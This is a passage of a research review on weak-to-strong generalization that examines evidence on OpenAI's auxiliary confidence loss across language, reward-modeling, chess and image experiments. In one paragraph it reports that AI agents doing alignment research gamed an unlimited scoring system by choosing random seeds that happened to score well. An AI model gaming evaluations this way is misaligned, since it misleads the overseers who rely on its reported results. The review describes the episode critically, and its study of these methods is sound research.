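The loss lowered the student's score with four of the five supervisors. With GPT2-Large, for example, PGR fell from 0.303 to 0.150. But the drops in score were small, between 0.006 and 0.014, and runs with different seeds often varied by that much. With the fifth supervisor, OPT-1.3B, the score rose by 0.036. Its runs without the loss varied far more than any others, so one very bad run may explain much of the gain. Averaged over all five supervisors, the score was 0.681 without the loss and 0.680 with it.

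The same team found that the loss helped with all five supervisors on SciQ, a yes/no classification task. Generating an answer may not explain the different results, because the two experiments also differed in other ways. The student on SciQ was a different model, Qwen-7B, and the gap between supervisor and ceiling was much wider, at 17 to 21 points of accuracy, compared with 0.07 to 0.10 on the slot-filling score. OpenAI's earlier results on language tasks suggested that the loss does little when the gap is small.

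Another complication is that Cui and colleagues' soft labels depended partly on the student's own predictions. The supervisors and the student split words into tokens differently, so the team couldn't copy probabilities from one model to the other. Instead, they multiplied the supervisor's token probabilities to get a probability for each whole word, then divided it among the student's tokens in proportions that depended on the student's confidence. They gave the remaining probability to other tokens according to the student's predictions.

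These labels therefore already partly reflect the student's own predictions. If the naive runs also used them, as the description implies, the confidence loss had less to add than it would have with the supervisor's labels alone.

In the team's preferred method, which combines all five supervisors and estimates how much their predictions vary, the type of label mattered much more than the confidence loss. Replacing hard labels with full soft labels raised the score from 0.656 to 0.721, while adding the loss raised it only from 0.718 to 0.721, well within the variation between seeds.

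The clearest sign of harm came from adding the confidence loss to a weighted sum of the training losses from all five supervisors. The score fell from 0.716 to 0.694 and PGR from 0.606 to 0.328. With three supervisors, the score fell from 0.711 to 0.694.

### Later chess and math experiments

Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained students on weak labels for both chess and math but did not compare against the confidence loss. Their "Internal Confidence" baseline is the method described above that selects examples by the supervisor's confidence. Their own method trains a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activity whether each label is correct, then keeps the labels the network rates highest.

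Their chess results show that naive finetuning can do much better than it did for OpenAI. The smallest Qwen3 supervisor found the right move in only 6.9% of puzzles, yet the 14-billion-parameter student reached 38.1% after training on its labels. The same student reached 39.9% with true labels, so its PGR was about 0.95 and almost none of the gap was left for a confidence loss to recover.

That figure is somewhat inflated, because the supervisor trained on only 10,000 puzzles while the students trained on 50,000. The small model reached 14.9% when it trained on 50,000 puzzles with true labels. Using that as the supervisor's score would still give a PGR of about 0.93.

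Results were much weaker with OLMo2, another family of models. The supervisor scored 28.5%, the 13-billion-parameter student scored 38.3% and the student's ceiling was 54.5%, for a PGR of about 0.38. An OLMo2 student would be a better test of the confidence loss on chess because it has far more room to improve.

For math, Uzunoğlu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the student writes its own solutions and is rewarded for those whose answers match the label. The confidence loss can't be added to this directly, because it changes the target of a cross-entropy loss and reinforcement learning has no such target. Researchers would have to change the reward instead, for example by also rewarding the answers the student gives most often.

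## What is known about the loss on reward modeling and preference data?

OpenAI published no accuracy or PGR results for the confidence loss on reward modeling, a task where naive finetuning recovered little of the performance gap. Researchers outside OpenAI have tested the loss on public preference data. In the most detailed of these tests, it helped slightly on one dataset and usually hurt slightly on another.

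A reward model learns from human comparisons to predict which of two replies a person would prefer. Developers use reward models to train chat assistants by reinforcement learning, which teaches the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Mistakes in the reward model can therefore end up in the assistant's behavior.

### OpenAI's experiment on ChatGPT comparisons

Burns and colleagues worked with a private mixture of datasets that OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Each comparison consists of a conversation ending with a user message, two possible replies, and a label showing which reply the human rater preferred. They trained each supervisor on half the comparisons and had it label the other half for the student. They left out the reinforcement learning step and measured only how often a model picked the preferred reply.

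Their models don't read the two replies side by side. The model reads the conversation with one reply and gives it a score, then does the same with the other reply. Its prediction depends on the difference between the scores:

f = σ(s₂ − s₁)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two scores, f is the probability that the person preferred the second reply, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 2 for the second reply gives about 0.88. The weak labels are soft because they are these probabilities, computed from the supervisor's scores. Students trained for one pass through the data in batches of 220, with no early stopping.

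On reward modeling, naive finetuning usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in size. Bootstrapping, the best method on chess, made no difference to reward modeling in preliminary runs.

Part of the problem was overfitting to the supervisor. When the student was much larger, its accuracy on the true preferences often rose at first, then began to fall well before the end of the single training pass. The student saw no example twice, so it can't have been memorizing particular labels. It was apparently learning the supervisor's mistakes as a general pattern. Stopping each run at its most accurate point would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points, though finding that point requires true labels. The figure may be slightly too high, since the best of many noisy measurements tends to overstate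 the true accuracy.

### Generative finetuning

Generative finetuning, an extra round of training before the student is trained on any weak labels, helped most. Burns and colleagues trained the student to predict the text of all the conversations and replies in the comparison data, much as in pretraining, without using people's preferences between replies. They hoped this would make the relevant differences between replies more prominent in the student's internal representations, so that poor labels would be enough to bring them out. Earlier research had found a similar effect in a model trained only to predict the text of online reviews, which came to represent whether a review was positive or negative.

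Generative finetuning raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. It also improved models trained on true labels, so the PGR calculation uses a strong ceiling that also had generative finetuning.

This adjustment doesn't make the comparison entirely fair, because the supervisors had no extra training. For example, if the supervisor scores 65%, the student 66% and the strong ceiling 75%, PGR is 0.10. If generative finetuning then adds 2 points to both the student and the ceiling, PGR rises to 3/12, or 0.25, although the student is still 9 points below the ceiling. In a further experiment, the team gave the supervisors the extra training too, and PGR still improved, which reduces this worry.

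The replies in the training text may also have helped the student. They shouldn't have revealed the raters' preferences, because they included replies the raters had ranked last. But some may have come from people or stronger models, and a student could learn from those what good answers look like. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest collecting replies only from weaker models in future experiments.

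Combining generative finetuning with early stopping on true labels brought PGR to about 30 to 40%, which the team considered competitive with their results on language tasks and chess. Because the early stopping relied on true labels, the result shows what a better stopping rule might achieve rather than what is possible with weak labels alone.

### Why is there no result for the confidence loss?

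Unlike in chess, the loss's threshold can be applied in reward modeling, because there are only two answers and researchers can balance them by changing which reply comes first. The loss can then use f from the formula above without modification. If the student already scores the second reply higher, the extra term pushes the two scores further apart.

Burns and colleagues don't say whether they tried the confidence loss on reward modeling. Their best method there, with a GPT-2-level supervisor and a student at about the level of GPT-3.5, was generative finetuning. The confidence loss could still give a smaller gain, as it could on chess, where bootstrapping was the best method.

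An appendix to the paper charts the agreement between students and supervisors on this task. The accompanying text discusses only the effect of student size, reporting that larger students agree with their supervisors less. This doesn't show how the confidence loss affects accuracy.

The loss might help with the overfitting seen in reward modeling, because it substantially reduced overfitting to weak labels on the language tasks. But early stopping at the ideal moment added only about 5 points of PGR to a baseline of about 10%. Most of the gap on reward modeling must therefore have another cause, and would remain if the loss only prevented this late decline. Burns and colleagues list the difference between the language and reward-modeling results as an open question.

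### Tests on public preference data

In *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025), Yao and colleagues tested the confidence loss with GPT-2 series models on CAI-Harmless, a dataset from Anthropic's work on training assistants to avoid harmful replies. They found a modest gain. They published the results in a bar chart with an axis from 92% to 98% accuracy, so the gain for each pair of models is known only approximately.

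They set the confidence weight at 0.2, below OpenAI's 0.5 and 0.75, because their batches were small. Small batches are a problem because the loss rounds exactly half of each batch up to 1, while the true answers in a random batch rarely split evenly. In a random batch of 16 from a balanced dataset, even a student that ranked every example correctly would have about 10% of its answers rounded the wrong way, on average. In a batch of 220, which OpenAI used for reward modeling, the figure would be less than 3%.

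The lower weight also makes the method much milder. The student's rounded answer now determines which side of 0.5 the target falls on only when the supervisor is unsure, with a weak label between 0.375 and 0.625. The modest gain is therefore evidence for a cautious version of the loss, but little evidence about OpenAI's settings.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* contains a more detailed test. It covers CAI-Harmless and HH-RLHF, another Anthropic dataset, in which people compared replies for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers used 4,000 examples to train each supervisor, 4,000 to train each student and 4,000 for testing. Students made one pass through the data in batches of 16. The test accuracies, in percent, were:

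| Supervisor → student | CAI-Harmless, naive | CAI-Harmless, confidence loss | HH-RLHF, naive | HH-RLHF, confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 → GPT2-Medium | 93.05 | 92.81 | 66.15 | 66.21 |
| GPT2 → GPT2-Large | 93.88 | 94.51 | 67.69 | 67.73 |
| GPT2-Medium → GPT2-Large | 95.47 | 95.40 | 67.93 | 68.08 |
| Qwen-1.8B → Qwen-7B | 96.45 | 96.40 | 68.45 | 68.80 |
| Qwen-1.8B → Qwen-14B | 96.03 | 95.65 | 66.03 | 67.73 |
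| Qwen-7B → Qwen-14B | 96.48 | 96.13 | 67.90 | 69.20 |

On CAI-Harmless, the loss lowered accuracy for five of the six pairs, by 0.05 to 0.38 points. On HH-RLHF, it raised accuracy for all six, but four of the gains were 0.35 points or less. With 4,000 test examples, an accuracy near 67% has a standard error of about 0.7 points from the choice of examples alone. Comparing two models on the same examples removes some of that noise, but the four small gains are still weak evidence. The gains of 1.70 and 1.30 points for the 14-billion-parameter students are more persuasive.

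The comparison favored the confidence loss, because the researchers tried two maximum weights and three warm-up lengths and reported the best result, while naive finetuning had no such settings to choose from. The small gains on HH-RLHF are therefore less impressive. On CAI-Harmless, even the best of the six settings usually failed to match the baseline, which is stronger evidence against the loss than the same result from a single setting would be.

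It is not certain which version of the loss the researchers ran. In their formula, the weight on the supervisor's labels rises during the warm-up, whereas in OpenAI's formula the weight on the student's own answers rises. If their formula is taken literally, the student would start by learning only from its own answers, with the supervisor's influence growing over the warm-up. This may be a notation error, since the researchers say they followed Burns and colleagues. But if the code matches the formula, they tested a rather different method.

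On HH-RLHF, the benefit seems to depend more on the size of the student than on the capability gap. The 14-billion-parameter student gained almost as much from a 7-billion-parameter supervisor as from a much smaller one. But the method hurt these same two pairings most on CAI-Harmless, so a large student isn't enough to make it work. One difference between the datasets is how much room they leave for improvement. Students already reach about 96% accuracy on CAI-Harmless but get about a third of the HH-RLHF examples wrong, although some of those errors may reflect disagreement among people that no model could predict.

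The largest student has only about eight times as many parameters as its smallest supervisor, far less than the widest gap OpenAI tested. The two large gains are interesting partly because they appeared at such small gaps.

#### Was it the student's own answers that helped?

The same table of results includes another loss, reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the places of the prediction and the label in the ordinary formula:

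−[f · log f_w + (1 − f) · log(1 − f_w)]

The loss is smallest when the student assigns probability 1 to whichever answer the supervisor rates as more likely, even if only slightly more likely. A weak label of 0.6 therefore pushes the student toward 1. The loss makes the student more confident without using the student's own answer as a target.

On HH-RLHF, reverse cross-entropy did almost as well as the confidence loss for the 14-billion-parameter students. Its accuracy was 67.45% with the smaller supervisor and 69.13% with the larger one, compared with 67.73% and 69.20% for the confidence loss. Reverse cross-entropy did slightly better for the other four supervisor-student pairs, and it had no settings to tune.

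So the gain on HH-RLHF may have little to do with letting the student disagree with its supervisor. The labels for this dataset probably have low confidence as well as low accuracy, and ordinary finetuning trains the student to make low-confidence predictions too. Either loss would counteract that. Measuring how often each student disagreed with its supervisor, and how often it was right when it did, would help separate the two explanations.

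### Using the supervisor's confidence instead

Several methods for preference data use the supervisor's confidence, as confidence thresholding did in OpenAI's experiments. For example, *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trained a strong model on the pairs of replies where a weak model's predictions for the two replies differed most. On HH-RLHF data, this aligned the strong model with preferences better than using all of the weak model's labels did. The tests covered pairs of models from two families, including a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model supervising a 7-billion-parameter one.

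*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes a baseline that discards these differences, adapted from Cui and colleagues' method for combining several supervisors. It adds up the weak models' log probabilities for each reply and treats the higher-scoring reply as the preferred one. The strong model then trains on that choice with direct preference optimization, which adjusts the model that writes the replies without training a separate reward model. A pair with nearly equal scores therefore becomes as definite a preference as a pair with very different scores.

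Good results from selecting labels the supervisor is confident in aren't evidence for the confidence loss, because selection doesn't protect the student from the supervisor's confident mistakes.

### Anthropic's experiment on chat preferences

Wen and colleagues used a chat preference task to test whether AI agents could do alignment research. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The team trained on the public datasets HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 and tested on held-out data from both. They also tested on held-out data from the benchmarks RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, which measured how well the student handled unfamiliar kinds of comparison.

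Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. The methods were:

- training on all of the weak labels
- training only on those where the supervisor was confident
- eliciting answers from the strong model without labels
- training the strong model to write critiques that help the weak one judge.

The confidence loss is not on this list. One chart describes a baseline as an implementation of weak-to-strong generalization from Burns and colleagues, but that baseline is most likely plain training on weak labels. We therefore can't infer from the 0.23 how the confidence loss would have performed.

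The team then had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents work on the problem in parallel. After 800 combined hours, their best PGR was 0.97. The agents could submit predictions to the scoring system without limit and sometimes exploited this, for instance by picking random seeds that happened to score well, so their scores are not directly comparable with an ordinary test result.

#### A method that rewards confidence

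One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, includes a reward for confident predictions. It begins with a probe, a small classifier that reads the student's internal activity and is used to find a consistent way of separating the two replies in each pair without labels. This doesn't establish which side of the separation means "preferred", so the method picks the side that agrees with most of the weak labels.

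The method then draws a new training set. It gives more weight to pairs where the probe and the weak label agree, especially if either is confident, and much less to pairs where they disagree. The student trains on this set for one ordinary pass, using the supervisor's soft labels.

Next comes a search that uses no labels. The method makes small random changes to the student's weights, scores the results on 200 training pairs, and moves the weights in the directions that raise the score. For each pair, the score is:

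(1 − |p − (1 − p′)|) · |2p − 1|

Here p is the student's probability that reply A is better than reply B, and p′ is its output when the two replies are swapped. If the student judges the replies consistently, p′ = 1 − p and the first factor is 1. The second factor is 0 when the student is completely unsure and 1 when it is certain.

If p is 0.9 and p′ is 0.2, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A student that favors whichever reply comes first might give 0.9 both times and would score only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A consistent student with low confidence, giving 0.55 and 0.45, would score 0.10. The swap test prevents the student from gaining confidence by always choosing the same position. OpenAI's rule that half of each batch must round to 1 guards against a similar failure.

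This part of the method resembles the confidence loss, since both reward the student for being sure of its own answers. But a student can score highly and still be wrong. For example, a student that always chose the longer reply with complete certainty would pass the swap test and get a perfect score. So the earlier steps have to point the student toward what people prefer before the search begins.

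The 0.93 therefore doesn't show how much rewarding confidence contributes. The method also changes which examples the student trains on, shows it both orderings of each pair and averages its answers over the two orderings at test time. It repeats the process with 16 seeds and combines the resulting models, leaving out the most extreme predictions. Any of these steps might improve accuracy without a reward for confidence. Wen and colleagues say the agents usually tested the parts of a method and dropped the ones that didn't help, but they give a PGR only for the complete method. To measure the contribution of the confidence factor, they would need to run the method again without it and keep everything else the same.

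This method also handles disagreements between the probe and the supervisor differently. It mostly avoids those examples, at least during the ordinary training pass, instead of shifting their targets.

Other methods the agents found use confidence differently. One trains first on the half of the data where the supervisor is most confident, then on everything, and reached a PGR of 0.68. Another reached 0.75 with a selection rule that, among other things, favors weak labels with moderate uncertainty, around 0.11 or 0.89. The rationale is that very confident labels may reflect a shortcut and very uncertain ones may be noise. Both methods did far better than the hand-tuned ones.

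#### The attempt at production scale

Wen and colleagues took one of the agents' methods, which had reached a PGR of 0.78 in the small experiment, and tried to transfer it to Anthropic's own training systems, using Sonnet 4.0 and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. Their best configuration improved the held-out result by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

The transferred method is closer to the confidence loss in that it also uses the strong model's own predictions to correct the supervisor's labels. Before any finetuning, it has the strong model pick the better reply, using several prompts and both orderings of the replies. It then estimates how reliable the supervisor is on different kinds of example and combines the supervisor's label with the strong model's prediction into a new label. The strong model's prediction outweighs the supervisor's label where the supervisor seems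 unreliable. The student trains on these new labels, and the method repeats the process twice with the student's updated predictions. The confidence loss is much cruder, since it gives the student's answer the same weight on every example in a batch.

Even this more careful correction failed on the production data, where Sonnet's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited these preferences badly by asking the model only to choose A or B in a single token. Letting it reason before answering might have produced stronger preferences. The confidence loss might face the same difficulty on preference data, though it uses the student's answers during finetuning, and these may be more informative than the model's first choice before finetuning.

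## Do repetitions with open models find the same gain on classification?

In experiments with open models, the confidence loss raised scores in most classification tests, but by much less than in OpenAI's best result. None of these experiments appears to have used a supervisor and student as far apart as the pair that produced that result.

### EleutherAI's test

EleutherAI came closest to repeating the original experiment, because it used the same datasets. Its supervisor was Qwen1.5 0.5B and its student was Llama 3 8B. It tested this pair on 25 datasets: OpenAI's 22, a second version of SciQ (one version had supporting passages and the other did not), and two more.

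The team excluded four of the 25 datasets, OpenBookQA and three from ETHICS, because the supervisor, the student and the strong ceiling all scored above 0.999 on them, which left no gap to recover. Scores that high are surprising for a half-billion-parameter model, and something in the formatting may have given the answers away. The results below cover the other 21 datasets.

EleutherAI's training and evaluation differed from OpenAI's. EleutherAI trained the students for up to three passes through the data using LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small set of added ones. The team stopped each student early, based on how well it matched the weak labels on a validation set, and measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC) instead of accuracy.

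EleutherAI's loss was close to OpenAI's. The confidence weight α was 0.5, as it was for all but OpenAI's largest students, but EleutherAI mentions no warm-up. OpenAI set the rounding threshold at the median of each batch. EleutherAI processed one example at a time and updated the model after every 32, so it used the median of the student's last 32 predictions. Some of those predictions came from just before the latest update, which should make little difference.

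With this setup, the student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets. The confidence loss did better than ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of them and worse on 5.

EleutherAI's statistical tests gave weaker support for a benefit than the count of 16 out of 21 suggests. A paired t-test gave a p-value of 0.135, and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test gave 0.079. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this favorable if the loss had no real effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Both tests were also one-sided, so they tested only for a benefit. Two-sided tests, which also allow for harm, would have roughly doubled both p-values. EleutherAI concluded that the evidence of a benefit on a typical dataset was weak.

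### Why 16 wins out of 21 can still be weak evidence

The sign test, which is simpler, gives a more impressive result. It counts only wins and losses and ignores the size of each difference. EleutherAI did not run this test. If each dataset were a fair coin toss, the probability of 16 or more wins in 21 would be about 0.013 (27,896 of 2,097,152 possible sequences).

The three tests give different results because they use different amounts of information. The t-test compares the average difference with how much the differences vary. A p-value of 0.135 means the average gain was only about 1.1 standard errors above zero, so with 21 datasets, the standard deviation of the differences was about four times their average.

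The Wilcoxon test falls between the other two. It ranks the differences from smallest to largest, ignoring direction, then compares the ranks of the wins with those of the losses. To give a p-value of 0.079, the five losses must have had an average rank of about 15 out of 21, and the 16 wins about 10. So the auxiliary loss helped often, but when it hurt, it tended to hurt by more than it helped.

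To see how this can happen, suppose 16 datasets gain 1 point each, one loses half a point and four lose 2.2 points each. The sign test still gives a p-value of 0.013, while the Wilcoxon test gives about 0.09 and the t-test about 0.14, both close to EleutherAI's figures. The average gain is only 0.3 points, and a dataset picked at random has almost a one-in-five chance of losing 2.2.

The p-value of 0.013 is also weak evidence because anyone who runs the sign test now already knows there were 16 wins. Researchers who can choose among several tests after seeing the data can usually find one that makes the result look better, and its p-value then understates how often chance alone would produce such a result. EleutherAI also tried three altered losses, of which this was the most promising. If all three were useless, the chance that at least one would win 16 or more times could be as high as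 0.04.

The sign test also treats the datasets as independent, although two of them are versions of SciQ. It only tests whether the auxiliary loss helps on more datasets than it hurts. A developer would also want to know how much the loss helps on average and how bad the failures are, and the t-test is more informative about both.

### Would OpenAI's results predict a larger effect?

EleutherAI compared its result with a chart by Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, which shows the loss's effect at different model sizes. OpenAI had found that the loss helped a lot only when the student was far larger than its supervisor, and that it slightly hurt small students. If the open models correspond to a part of the chart where the loss made little difference, the two results don't conflict.

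Locating the open models on that chart takes some guesswork, because OpenAI gives sizes only as fractions of GPT-4's pretraining compute. EleutherAI assumed that GPT-4 has around 2 trillion parameters. It also assumed that compute is proportional to parameters times training tokens, and that tokens are proportional to parameters. Compute then grows with the square of the number of parameters:

compute ∝ parameters × tokens ∝ parameters²

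Llama 3 8B has 1/250 of the parameters assumed for GPT-4, and the Qwen supervisor has 1/4,000. If compute scales with the square of the parameter count, they would have 1/62,500 and 1/16,000,000 of GPT-4's compute. The supervisor would then be at the very bottom of OpenAI's range and the student in the lower part of it. EleutherAI circled this region on the chart and observed that the loss had little effect there.

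The assumption about tokens is doubtful because developers often train small open models on far more text than this rule implies. Meta reported using more than 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3. If tokens were proportional to parameters, GPT-4 would have needed 250 times as many, or about 3,750 trillion, which is far beyond any disclosed training run.

If all three models were instead trained on the same amount of text, compute would be proportional to parameters alone. Llama 3 8B would have 1/250 of GPT-4's compute and the supervisor 1/4,000. This would make the student 250 times larger on OpenAI's scale than EleutherAI estimated. GPT-4 might also use only some of its parameters for each token, as many large models do, which would move both open models further up the scale.

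EleutherAI's conclusion probably still holds after this correction, but for a different reason. By EleutherAI's estimate, the student is too small for the loss to do much. The corrected estimate makes the student larger but puts its compute at only 16 times its supervisor's, rather than 256 times, and OpenAI found that the loss often doesn't help when this gap is small. Neither estimate is precise. The models also come from different families, and a newer model may do better than an older one that used the same compute.

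EleutherAI's weak result is compatible with OpenAI's strong one but doesn't support it, because a loss that didn't help at any model size would probably have produced much the same result. EleutherAI warns that its negative findings may not apply to larger models.

### EleutherAI's other methods

EleutherAI found neither of the other two altered losses convincingly better than plain cross-entropy. The entropy loss leaves the student's answer unrounded and so penalizes uncertainty. The confidence-window loss is ordinary cross-entropy, but it skips any example on which the student's confidence is above the median confidence of the weak labels. The supervisor therefore can't override the student's confident answers, even when they are wrong.

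The team also tried relying on the student's judgment by having a trained student relabel its own training data, training a fresh copy on the new labels, and repeating the process. This brought no consistent improvement. They also dropped the 10% of examples where a simple classifier using the student's internal activity disagreed most with the weak labels, but this did not consistently help either.

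EleutherAI suggests that naive finetuning may already elicit nearly all of the student's knowledge about these tasks. If so, no change to the loss could help much. A PGR below 1 doesn't rule this out, because the strong ceiling is trained on true labels and may gain knowledge that the student model lacked before finetuning.

### Later results on text

At least four later papers report text classification results for both the plain confidence loss and naive finetuning. In most of them the loss is a baseline for a new method to beat, so researchers have less reason to tune it carefully. Careful tuning probably matters more for the confidence loss than for naive finetuning, because the loss has extra settings.

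The incentives differ from paper to paper. Cui and colleagues build the confidence loss into their own method, so they had a reason to want it to work. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* promotes rival losses, but it also tuned the confidence loss in its tests on preference data and may have done the same for classification. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* used the default settings in OpenAI's code.

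*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* tuned every method by its loss on validation data. If that loss used weak labels, the tuning would have favored settings that make the student imitate its supervisor.

The table gives test accuracy in percent. It includes only students with a single supervisor.

| Source | Dataset | Supervisor → student | α | Naive | Confidence loss | Change |
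|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | SciQ | GPT2-Large → Qwen-7B | not given | 80.8 | 82.8 | +2.0 |
| | SciQ | OPT-1.3B → Qwen-7B | not given | 80.7 | 84.1 | +3.4 |
| | SciQ | Pythia-1.4B → Qwen-7B | not given | 77.5 | 79.3 | +1.8 |
| | SciQ | BLOOM-1B1 → Qwen-7B | not given | 82.3 | 84.3 | +2.0 |
| | SciQ | TinyLlama → Qwen-7B | not given | 83.2 | 83.8 | +0.6 |
| | CosmosQA | GPT2-Large → Qwen-7B | not given | 65.2 | 65.1 | −0.1 |
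| | CosmosQA | OPT-1.3B → Qwen-7B | not given | 68.7 | 70.4 | +1.7 |
| | CosmosQA | Pythia-1.4B → Qwen-7B | not given | 68.5 | 73.1 | +4.6 |
| *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | SciQ | GPT-2 → Qwen-14B | apparently 0.5 | 77.90 | 82.20 | +4.30 |
| | BoolQ | GPT-2 → Qwen-14B | apparently 0.5 | 65.89 | 62.22 | −3.67 |
| | CosmosQA | GPT-2 → Qwen-14B | apparently 0.5 | 71.99 | 73.37 | +1.38 |
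| | SciQ | Qwen-1.8B → Qwen-14B | apparently 0.5 | 88.10 | 89.50 | +1.40 |
| | BoolQ | Qwen-1.8B → Qwen-14B | apparently 0.5 | 80.85 | 82.53 | +1.68 |
| | CosmosQA | Qwen-1.8B → Qwen-14B | apparently 0.5 | 81.37 | 81.34 | −0.03 |
| *Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* | Amazon Polarity | Qwen-1.8B → Qwen-7B | 0.5 or 0.75 | 95.50 | 95.80 | +0.30 |
| | Amazon Polarity | Qwen-1.8B → Qwen-14B | 0.5 or 0.75 | 95.90 | 96.50 | +0.60 |
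| | Amazon Polarity | Qwen-7B → Qwen-14B | 0.5 or 0.75 | 96.40 | 96.90 | +0.50 |
| *Distribution Shifts* | Amazon-WILDS | Llama-3.2-1B → Llama-3.1-8B | not given | 70.23 | 70.02 | −0.21 |
| | Amazon-WILDS | Qwen2.5-0.5B → Qwen2.5-7B | not given | 68.61 | 68.18 | −0.43 |
| | Amazon-WILDS, shifted | Llama-3.2-1B → Llama-3.1-8B | not given | 68.60 | 68.19 | −0.41 |
| | Amazon-WILDS, shifted | Qwen2.5-0.5B → Qwen2.5-7B | not given | 67.69 | 67.12 | −0.57 |
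| | Amazon-WILDS, shifted | Qwen2.5-0.5B → Qwen2.5-14B | not given | 70.97 | 70.82 | −0.15 |
| | MedQA, shifted | Qwen2.5-0.5B → Meditron-7B | not given | 26.00 | 26.30 | +0.30 |
| | MedQA, shifted | Qwen2.5-0.5B → Meditron-70B | not given | 27.57 | 27.54 | −0.03 |

The loss raised accuracy in 15 of the 24 comparisons, but the count isn't very meaningful because many of them share a student, a dataset or a research team. The results are easier to interpret one dataset at a time.

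The gain is most consistent on SciQ, a dataset of science questions. The loss helped in all seven comparisons there, which covered seven supervisors and two sizes of student. Cui and colleagues trained each student three times, and the average PGR over their five supervisors rose from about 0.52 to 0.63. The improvement is real but modest compared with the increase from 0.25 to nearly 0.80 that OpenAI reported at its widest gap between supervisor and student.

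The loss's effect is less predictable on CosmosQA, which tests commonsense reading comprehension, and the supervisor's accuracy evidently doesn't determine it. GPT2-Large and OPT-1.3B were equally accurate as supervisors, at 64.2%, yet the loss did nothing for GPT2-Large's student and added 1.7 points for OPT-1.3B's. With Pythia-1.4B, which was only slightly more accurate, it added 4.6 points and raised PGR from 0.16 to 0.40, the largest increase in the table.

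On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, the loss helped with one supervisor and did serious harm with the other. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, the student ended up 2.7 points less accurate than GPT-2 itself, and PGR fell from 0.04 to −0.11. The researchers report no repeated runs, so an unlucky run may explain part of the drop. But a developer without true labels could not easily tell whether the loss had helped or hurt. EleutherAI, whose own results were mixed, similarly says that someone has to check how a model has generalized, using a more reliable signal than the weak supervision.

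The gains on Amazon Polarity, a set of positive and negative product reviews, are small in absolute terms. The test set had 1,000 reviews, so an increase of 0.3 to 0.6 points means the student got three to six more right. Naive finetuning had already reached about 96% accuracy.

*Distribution Shifts* reports the least favorable results, with the loss lowering accuracy in six of seven comparisons. In the rows marked "shifted", the supervisor learned from one kind of data and labeled another. For Amazon-WILDS, it trained on reviews by some people and labeled reviews by others. For the medical questions, it trained on Indian exams and labeled American ones. The two unshifted rows are closer to OpenAI's setup, and the loss lowered accuracy there too.

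Two features of this study may have put the loss at a disadvantage. The researchers say they trained only a linear classifier on top of a frozen student, which gives the student far less freedom to change than full finetuning does. The gap between supervisor and ceiling was also only 1.6 to 1.7 points on unshifted Amazon-WILDS, compared with 10 to 29 points on SciQ.

### Results on images

The best-replicated gain outside OpenAI is in image classification. Two teams used AlexNet, an image network from 2012, to supervise a much stronger vision transformer, ViT-B/8, on the ImageNet dataset. The student had learned from unlabeled images through a method called DINO. The confidence loss raised accuracy by 1.43 points in *Distribution Shifts* and by 1.38 in *Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*. *Distribution Shifts* averaged ten runs, with standard deviations of about 0.1 point, so its gain is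 unlikely to be due to chance.

The two results aren't fully independent, since the first team used OpenAI's original implementation and both used a pair of models from OpenAI's work. The gain depends on the student. When the second team replaced the vision transformer with a ResNet-50, an older type of network also trained with DINO, the loss made no difference.

*Vision Superalignment* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested the loss on several more pairs of image models. In many of the experiments, the student also received true labels, so those results are a poor guide to weak-to-strong training. The table includes only the tests in which the student learned from the supervisor's labels alone. The baseline is knowledge distillation, which trains the student to match the supervisor's probabilities, much as naive finetuning does.

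| Source | Dataset | Supervisor → student | α | Baseline | Confidence loss | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* | ImageNet | AlexNet → ResNet-50 | 0.5 or 0.75 | 61.70 | 61.69 | −0.01 |
| | ImageNet | AlexNet → ViT-B/8 | 0.5 or 0.75 | 66.68 | 68.06 | +1.38 |
| *Distribution Shifts* | ImageNet | AlexNet → ViT-B/8 | not given | 66.83 | 68.26 | +1.43 |
| | iWildCam, shifted | AlexNet → ViT-B/8 | not given | 46.82 | 47.97 | +1.15 |
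| | Camelyon17, shifted | AlexNet → ViT-B/8 | not given | 67.83 | 68.90 | +1.07 |
| | FMoW, shifted | AlexNet → ViT-B/8 | not given | 25.68 | 24.75 | −0.93 |
| Guo and colleagues | ImageNet | ResNet50 → ViT-B | not given | 82.32 | 82.38 | +0.06 |
| | iNaturalist | weaker network → ViT-B | not given | 71.57 | 71.73 | +0.16 |
| | CIFAR-100 | ShuffleNet-V1 → ResNet32×4 | not given | 77.92 | 78.25 | +0.33 |
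| | CIFAR-100 | ShuffleNet-V1 → WRN-40-2 | not given | 76.45 | 76.37 | −0.08 |
| | CIFAR-100 | MobileNet-V2 → VGG13 | not given | 72.13 | 72.51 | +0.38 |
| | CIFAR-100 | MobileNet-V2 → ResNet50 | not given | 73.32 | 74.48 | +1.16 |
| | CIFAR-100 | ShuffleNet-V2 → ResNet32×4 | not given | 78.27 | 78.81 | +0.54 |

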